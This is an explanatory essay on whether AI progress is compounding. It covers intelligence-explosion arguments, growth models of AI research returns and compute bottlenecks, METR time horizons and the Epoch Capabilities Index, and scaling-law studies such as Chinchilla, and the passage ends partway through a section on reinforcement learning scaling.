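# Is AI progress compounding? The evidence from models, scaling, trends, experiments, history and forecasts

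## What it would mean for AI progress to compound

AI progress compounds if gains in AI raise the rate of further gains. The usual mechanism is research. A company's researchers use its current model to write code, propose experiments and analyse results, and the next model arrives sooner or is better than it would have been without that help. The competing explanation for fast progress is that companies keep adding money, chips and people, and that AI would improve more slowly if they stopped. Both explanations can fit the trend of the last few years, but they lead to very different forecasts.

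I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the idea that AI progress could compound in 1965. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

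"Unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose that each machine does design a better one, but the successive gains on some scale are 16 points, then 8, 4, 2 and so on. The total gain never exceeds 32 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something that AI cannot supply. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had earlier recast Good's argument as a question about growth rates, namely how much a system gains by reinvesting its thinking in better thinking, and called it an open problem.

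Yudkowsky also popularised the term recursive self-improvement, for AI that contributes to the making of better AI, which then contributes more. Usage varies a good deal. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, some writers apply the term to any technology that helps to improve itself, which takes in nearly everything since the stone axe, while others reserve it for a process that needs no humans at all. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, an acceleration that sustains itself, with each round of improvement coming faster than the last. (Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter mathematical definition, in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time.)

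### Three claims

People who argue about whether AI progress is compounding tend to conflate three claims: that progress is fast, that its rate is rising, and that AI is causing the rise. Progress can be fast at a constant rate, and the rate can rise for reasons other than AI doing research.

The table shows an imaginary index of AI capability, starting at 100, over four years under three assumptions. Each year's gain is in brackets.

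| | Steady rate | Single step up | Rate rises every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 115 (+15) | 115 (+15) | 115 (+15) |
| Year 2 | 130 (+15) | 130 (+15) | 135 (+20) |
| Year 3 | 145 (+15) | 160 (+30) | 160 (+25) |
| Year 4 | 160 (+15) | 190 (+30) | 190 (+30) |

The steady column gains sixty points in four years, which may be very fast, but its rate never increases. In the middle column the rate doubles once and then stays constant, while in the last column it rises every year. At the end of year 4, the middle and last columns have the same score and the same latest gain. Their scores differ only at year 2, by five points, a gap that ordinary measurement error could produce or hide. If both patterns continue to year 8, the middle column reaches 310 and the last column reaches 360.

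Arguments about real data depend on this distinction, sometimes with only a few data points to settle it. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) starts from a finding by the research organisation METR that models at the AI company Anthropic have lately improved about twice as fast as before. Linch allows that the doubling might be a one-time jump, but suggests that fourfold and eightfold speed-ups may soon follow. The doubling alone supports the middle and last columns equally. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single step, at Anthropic's model Mythos, and no other change of pace, but argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out.

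The table doesn't show causes. A company that began to expand its data centres twice as fast could produce exactly the middle column, even if AI wrote none of its code. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* similarly attributes one measured speed-up to companies rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from a low base. It expects the pace to drop once reinforcement learning already uses a sizable share of the total. AI could also cause a one-time speed-up. For example, a coding assistant might double every researcher's output and then get no better at anything that matters for research. That would be compounding, because a gain in AI raised the rate of later gains, but the process would stop there.

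*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the feedback mathematically and concludes that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient" evidence that improvements are amplifying each other. Progress can be fast without amplification if there are enough chips and researchers, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may at first work too slowly for anyone to distinguish it from ordinary progress.

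### The inputs, and why a straight line proves little

A better model depends on compute, researchers, data and algorithms. Compute is the processing power companies use to train models, run experiments and run finished models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers devise and test improvements. Data is the text, code, images and practice problems from which a model learns. Algorithms are the methods, and better ones reach the same performance with less compute.

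Algorithms differ from the other three because research produces them, so AI can contribute to its own progress by helping with that research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match the language prediction of GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. They note that a fuller measure would count what models can do with their training and account for methods that help large models more than small ones. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A model trained with ten times as many operations as its predecessor, using methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute.

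AI that helps with research speeds up the researchers' work, but as Linch notes, it does not directly give a company more chips or data. Better models can also lead to more chips, though more slowly, by earning revenue that pays for them. Cunningham and colleagues include this among their feedback loops. Progress attributed to investment may therefore be partly a result of earlier progress in AI.

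Most charts of AI progress have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples rather than equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 4 to 8. A quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially, and on this axis it forms a straight line because it rises by the same height each year. The yearly additions get larger (1, 2, 4, 8), which is why the growth feels like acceleration, but the proportional growth rate stays the same. If that rate were increasing, the line would bend upwards.

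Exponential growth of this kind can come entirely from outside inputs. If a model's ability doubles whenever its training compute doubles, and investors pay for twice as much compute every year, then ability doubles every year without AI contributing anything. If the compute budget stopped growing, ability would stop growing too. Cunningham and colleagues use a definition of self-sustaining acceleration that excludes this case, because it requires AI systems to be enough to speed up progress with no growth in human labour, compute or any other outside input. Nobody has been able to test whether the AI industry meets this definition, because its inputs have all been growing at once. Other fields give some reason to doubt that it does. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has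 taken ever more research effort.

An upward bend can also mislead, because a total can accelerate while each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* plots the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, on a logarithmic axis. The line looks nearly straight, but it bends upward, since revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and, at an annualised rate, 8 in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, each at a roughly steady pace, so the total accelerated as Anthropic's share of it rose.

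### What the two main measures count

Single tests of AI ability, called benchmarks, wear out quickly, because models soon score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, stitches many benchmarks into one score per model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI sets it out, every model has a capability *C* and every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the expected score is

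expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure estimates *C*, *D* and *α* from all the known scores together, without using the models' release dates or the amount of compute that went into them.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, and only the differences between them are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a score of 150. How much a given difference changes a model's results depends on the benchmark. A model must gain about 13 points on the scale to go from an expected 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which scores about 126 on the scale,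 got 92% on grade-school word problems and 1% on mock papers for a hard American school mathematics contest. GPT-5 got 87% on the mock papers.

METR's measure, the time horizon, uses a more natural unit, which is the time a skilled human needs for a task. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and times them, or estimates the time where it has no reliable measurement. It runs the model several times on each task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same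 length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

When a model's time horizon doubles, the tasks it completes half the time have become twice as long, but the amount of work it can automate does not necessarily double. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, explains that a model which needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more labour. The same note estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. With uncertainty that wide, one model's horizon is weak evidence about the pace of progress. The slope across many models, with horizons from seconds to hours, is much more reliable, though METR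 now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

When Epoch AI launched its index, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. If that ratio held, the 15 points a year in the table's steady column would mean three doublings, or an eightfold increase in the time horizon, each year. Progress in the same models could then be called constant on the index and explosive on the time horizon.

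*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. If so, the question of whether capabilities are accelerating has no answer. The mathematical point is correct, since rescaling the axis can turn any rising curve into a straight line. Epoch AI treats its scale as linear, so that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in those points. A claim of acceleration therefore applies only to a stated measure, and it is more convincing if several measures built in different ways show the same thing.

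Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raises a different worry, that benchmark scores can climb without much improvement in other abilities that research needs, such as choosing a question or seeing that an approach has failed. This can happen because companies now train models heavily on problems that a computer can mark right or wrong, and benchmarks consist largely of such problems. The scores would still be real, but they would be weaker evidence about compounding than they look.

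### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical model of AI research can show how strong the feedback must be before progress speeds itself up, and which shortages would stop it, but researchers still have to measure that strength. Scaling studies supply part of the measurement by estimating how much performance a given amount of compute, data or research effort produces. A capability trend shows how fast AI is improving on one scale and, with enough data, whether that rate is changing, but it doesn't show why.

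Experiments measure the effect of AI by comparing researchers' output on tasks done with it and on comparable tasks done without it. But the tasks last hours or days, and finishing them sooner may not speed up the research if programmers then just wait longer for chips. Records from inside the AI companies come closer to the real process because they cover unreleased models and actual research projects. The companies choose what to measure and publish, though, so an outside assessment with access to the same records is useful even when parts of it stay secret.

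History and old forecasts show what informed people concluded from fast progress in 1960, 1985 or 2016, how sure they were, and whether they were right. We cannot use them to measure the feedback in today's systems.

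## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Most models of AI that improves AI start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives growth. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured so that A doubles when a given level of performance needs half as much compute. Let L be research effort, which for now means the number of researchers. The growth rate of A, in suitable units of time, is then

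g = L^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much extra research effort speeds up software progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast, but λ is probably lower because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves. At β = 1, every doubling of software quality halves the rate at which the same team can improve it.

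If the number of researchers stays constant, the software's growth rate falls. With β = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the second takes 24 months and the third takes 48, because the software improves by the same absolute amount each year.

Now suppose AI does all the research. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes g = A^(λ − β). As software improves, there are more researchers, but new ideas are harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 1.2, doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2.3, which is more than enough to double the effort again.

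The table shows how many months each doubling takes when β = 1.

| | Fixed number of humans | AI researchers, λ = 0.6 | AI researchers, λ = 1 | AI researchers, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd doubling | 24 | 15.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| 3rd doubling | 48 | 20.9 | 12 | 9.1 |
| 4th doubling | 96 | 27.6 | 12 | 7.9 |
| 5th doubling | 192 | 36.4 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Ten doublings in all | 1,023 years | 47 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

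At λ = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, and at λ = 0.6, about 1.32 times as long. Even at λ = 0.6, automating research cuts the time for ten doublings from a thousand years to 47, but progress still slows down.

A λ above 1 is unrealistic, and the table uses it only to keep the arithmetic simple. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the last. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and the gap between λ and β determines how sharply it does.

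Taken literally, the last column reaches infinite quality in just under eight years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this is harder to achieve than such models suggest, because each generation of AI takes time to produce the next. Quality can become infinite at a finite date only if this generation time rapidly approaches zero. If every generation took three months, and successive generations multiplied quality by 2, 4, 8 and so on, growth would be faster than exponential but quality would never become infinite.

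### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r from history without knowing λ and β separately. If software efficiency grew at a steady rate while research effort also grew, the extra effort must have raised the growth rate by as much as the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas lowered it. In that case, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, r is 1, and if efficiency triples while effort doubles, r is about 1.6.

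Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often cite the finding by Bloom and his co-authors that steady growth takes ever more research effort. This finding implies that β is above zero, so a fixed team of humans would make slower and slower progress, but it doesn't imply that r is below 1. An industry with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 would fit Bloom's pattern and would still take off if its products could do its research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that each improvement can need more work than the last and still arrive sooner, if more contributors work in parallel and share their results. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate a model of AI improving AI and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find as well. That makes an explosion less likely, but how much less depends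 on the size of β relative to λ.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates of r for software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) estimated r from the history of computer chess. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) estimated it from computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) from both vision and language models.

| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
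|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Three of the four ranges include 1, so they are compatible with progress either speeding up or slowing down. Only the range for language models, the most relevant field here, excludes 1. That estimate should still be treated with caution, because these ratios come from decades in which researchers were also getting far more compute for their experiments, and attributing all of the progress to the researchers makes r too high.

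In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the best-known case that an explosion is plausible. They imagine AI systems that handle all of AI development on their own, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model. Research effort would then grow with software quality, as in the table's last three columns. They put r between 1 and 4, based on how quickly software in various fields has doubled in efficiency relative to the growth of research inputs. If r is in that range and AI does all the research, progress accelerates without new chips or people, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

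Full automation is a strong assumption. In METR's *Notes* in February 2026, Thomas Kwa described a simple model that predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. The other strong assumption is that a growing population of AI researchers could stay useful with a fixed number of chips.

### Adding experiments

The equation so far assumes that research takes only thinking, but AI researchers also run experiments, which need chips. If better software doubles the number of AI researchers while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has half as much compute for experiments.

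The simplest way to include this is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which research effort is E^γ · L^(1−γ), where E is experiment compute, γ is its share of the total, and L is the number of researchers. With E fixed, doubling L multiplies effort by 2^(1−γ) instead of 2. The condition for acceleration becomes (1 − γ) · r > 1, so an r of 1.2 is too low if compute's share is more than a sixth. Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two-thirds of research spending, which would require an r above 3. Eth and Davidson's range reaches that high, but none of the central estimates in the table does.

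Cobb-Douglas is a fairly optimistic assumption, because research output can grow without limit as a company adds researchers, even if compute stays fixed. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Cobb-Douglas has σ = 1, and a lower σ means that compute and researchers are poorer substitutes for each other. Suppose the two have equal weight, and a company multiplies its AI researchers by 100 while its experiment compute stays the same. Cobb-Douglas predicts ten times as much research. With σ = 0.5, the company gets 1.98 times as much, and even an infinite number of researchers would only double its original output.

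Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which growth accelerates indefinitely. If σ is above 1, the condition is r > 1, just as if compute didn't matter. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then have caused an explosion without any AI.

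Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, compute got much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by using much more compute per person, and the size of the response gives σ. Their estimate, from 27 firm-years of data, was 2.58, which implies easy substitution.

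They then changed one assumption, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its best model, because larger models need larger experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

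Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, which would make research compute nine times training compute, not a third of it. An error of the same size every year would drop out of the regression, but a ratio that changed over the decade could badly distort the result.

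Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers can learn about large models from small ones. A company that can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes that this ability to extrapolate stays constant. If AI researchers became steadily better at extrapolating, the shortage of compute would ease as the AI improved, unless new methods can only be tested at full scale.

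### How strong is the loop now?

AI does only part of AI research today, so doubling software quality less than doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by analyzing each link in the loop separately. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, so one weak link can hold back the entire loop. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating with no growth in outside inputs, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless companies keep adding chips and people.

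Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate each link. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year or so, which makes the return to research 1. Each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute has gone with a gain of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a doubling corresponds to about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which requires each point to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

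The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, though Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Using 9% and multiplying the links together gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

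This is an average over more than a year, and the gains may have come mostly at the end. If uplift had reached 2 after the first twelve points and then doubled over the last four, each of those four points would have raised it by 19%, enough to satisfy the condition. Cunningham and colleagues believe the link is strengthening, and observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

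Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. AI helps more with some parts of research than with others, and further gains in the easy parts eventually stop mattering. Suppose that training has two stages and AI learns to make only one of them cheaper. Once that stage costs almost nothing, the other accounts for nearly the whole cost, and further savings on the first barely reduce the total. Some improvements also have hard ceilings. For example, low-level code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to help with the parts of research that are limiting it.

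These growth models also separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research for the loop to run. AI could advance quickly in mathematics and software, where a computer can easily check the answers, while progress in messier work stayed slow. A company might then truthfully report that its research was accelerating while most of its customers noticed little change. Spillovers could close the gap, for instance if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn from much less data.

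Training compute could also break the feedback loop, because some algorithms improve a model only if it is large enough. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually have no effect until a company has more training compute. They add what seems an important qualification, that companies have had little reason to look for methods suited to small training runs and might find many if they stopped getting new chips.

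If chips do keep arriving, a slower loop also runs through revenue. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields that speed each other up, together with an economic loop of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues build on that work and show that the software and economic loops add together. With a software loop of 0.56, economic loops totaling just over 0.44 would be enough to make the whole system's acceleration self-sustaining.

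### Does the loop need to be 5 to 10 times stronger?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to claim that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. That range implies a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.56 that follows from a fourfold uplift.

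The gap is easier to understand with the calculation in a single line. Over the 16 points since early 2025, the strength of the loop is

strength = r × 6.5 × s × ln(uplift) / 16

where s is the share of research effort that comes from labour. Cunningham and colleagues leave s out of their headline comparison (in effect setting it to 1), but they warn that research output rises by less than people's productivity, because people are only one of the inputs. If labour counts for a third and compute for the rest, which is roughly how the spending divides, a fourfold uplift makes research only 1.6 times as productive.

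The uplift is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Kwa infers from Anthropic's code output that its researchers gain more than 2 times. The table shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be under different assumptions. A number below 1 means it is already strong enough.

| Uplift since early 2025 | r = 1, s = 1 | r = 1, s = 1/3 | r = 1.89, s = 1 | r = 1.89, s = 1/3 |
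|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 7.3 | 22 | 3.9 | 12 |
| 2 times | 3.6 | 11 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 4 times | 1.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

Naam's 5 to 10 corresponds closely to an r of 1, a labour share of a third and an uplift between 2 and 4. Those values are reasonable, but so are many of the others. Moving from the lowest uplift to the highest changes the answer by a factor of four, and counting labour as a third of effort changes it by a factor of three. Raising r to Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models nearly halves the shortfall. With that r, a fourfold uplift and no shortage of compute, the shortfall disappears.

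The 6.5 points are the best-measured part of the calculation, so better data on the index would do little to settle the matter. It would help much more to know how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and whether chips or people are holding that research back. The labour share of a third may also be too pessimistic, since an AI that picks better experiments makes the chips more productive as well. All the numbers in the table are averages, like the 9%, and would be too high if the loop had recently strengthened. Naam says that he could be wrong and that better data is needed. He published in September 2026. METR later guessed, in a report on Anthropic that Noahpinion quotes, that AI had caused perhaps 80% of an acceleration there.

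### Capability and efficiency

All of these models measure research effort on a single scale, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, thinks this is implausible for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

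An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for its share of the work, but progress is limited by the work that humans still have to do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the population of AI researchers never grows. Tadepalli defines a separate r for each, and the smaller one determines whether progress accelerates in the long run.

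For efficiency, he divides growth in software efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by growth in the staff of AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. These ratios use the logarithms of yearly growth, so the result is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He then fits a curve to the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. The curve implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which a fixed stock of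 chips could not supply. The resulting capability return is 3.45, far above the threshold.

To account for the uncertainty, he drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

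Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose, and small changes to the inputs move the central estimate across the threshold. His rate of efficiency progress is a weighted average of four estimates, one of which is about a tenth the size of the others. He gives half the weight to the only estimate that measures the cost of running models. With equal weights, the efficiency return would be about 0.92. It would be 0.80 if experiment compute counted as a research input alongside staff, an alternative he uses for the upper end of his range for input growth.

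The estimated capability return of 3.45 leaves more room for error, but the evidence for it is weaker than such a high estimate suggests. Only 15 tasks with measured human times are long enough for the main fit. If Tadepalli starts the fit at one hour instead of four, the capability return drops to about 1.4, still above the threshold of 1. The all-or-nothing assumption also doesn't hold for real models, since GPT-5 completes some tasks near its horizon and fails others. Still, efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws, and that result doesn't depend on where either return falls relative to 1.

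Tadepalli's 49% is compatible with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that AI adds too little to research effort today for the loop to sustain acceleration. He asks where progress would eventually lead if efficiency and capability kept responding to research as they have in recent years, and by then AI could supply most of the effort. Both estimate that the returns to research are very close to 1, so modest errors in measuring progress or effort could change either conclusion.

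Tadepalli's model makes an explosion look too likely because it includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments cannot stop one. Two other simplifications could make an explosion look too unlikely. AI never takes over research completely in the model, and an AI with better judgement than any human about which directions to pursue is equivalent to a cheaper AI that does the same job adequately. Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on such superhuman judgement.

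## What scaling studies show about inputs and returns

Growth models of AI require an estimate of how much a model improves when its developer spends more on it. Researchers make this estimate by training many models of different sizes and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. They usually score each model by its loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

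Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and as many as 1.5 billion. They found that loss L falls as a power of training compute C:

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Using ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship". But the trends were also very regular and held over more than six orders of magnitude, so a company could roughly predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

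Kaplan and colleagues were less successful in working out how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. They recommended that a company with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Kaplan and colleagues had measured some losses partway through long training runs, which made training on less text look less effective than it is. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters, and beat it on a wide range of tasks.

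### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the reducible error, which comes from the model's limited size and limited training. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute is about 6ND.

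The table starts from Chinchilla and multiplies both N and D by the square root of 10 in each row.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Total loss | Reducible error | Reducible error, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.175 | 0.104 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.124 | 0.069 |
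| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.088 | 0.046 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining reducible error, so halving that error takes about a hundred times the compute. Each further reduction of the same size requires a larger multiple of compute. Cutting the error by 0.05 takes 4.5 times Chinchilla's compute, a second cut of 0.05 multiplies that total by 7, and a third multiplies the new total by 16.

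The last column uses a correction by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's charts and found that the published formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed, and rounding the exponents for publication had made the fit worse. With the corrected values, halving the reducible error takes about 50 times the compute instead of 100. The correction also removes a contradiction in the original paper, whose formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter although Chinchilla was trained on 20.

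The advice to scale parameters and text together still holds, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). The formula is less reliable for forecasting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller training runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute grew. The bottom row of the table is therefore much less certain than the second.

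Diminishing returns in loss don't necessarily mean diminishing returns in ability. Total loss falls by less than 4% in the first tenfold step. But in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a gain of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, enough to raise a model's expected score on the ARC-AGI puzzles from 20% to more than 80%.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

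These formulas describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies now do much more reinforcement learning after pre-training than they used to, and let models reason at length before answering. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pre-training. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1, its first reasoning model, and o3.

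Khatri and colleagues ran reinforcement learning experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, ten times C_mid produces 91% of the gain and a hundred times produces 99%. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000.

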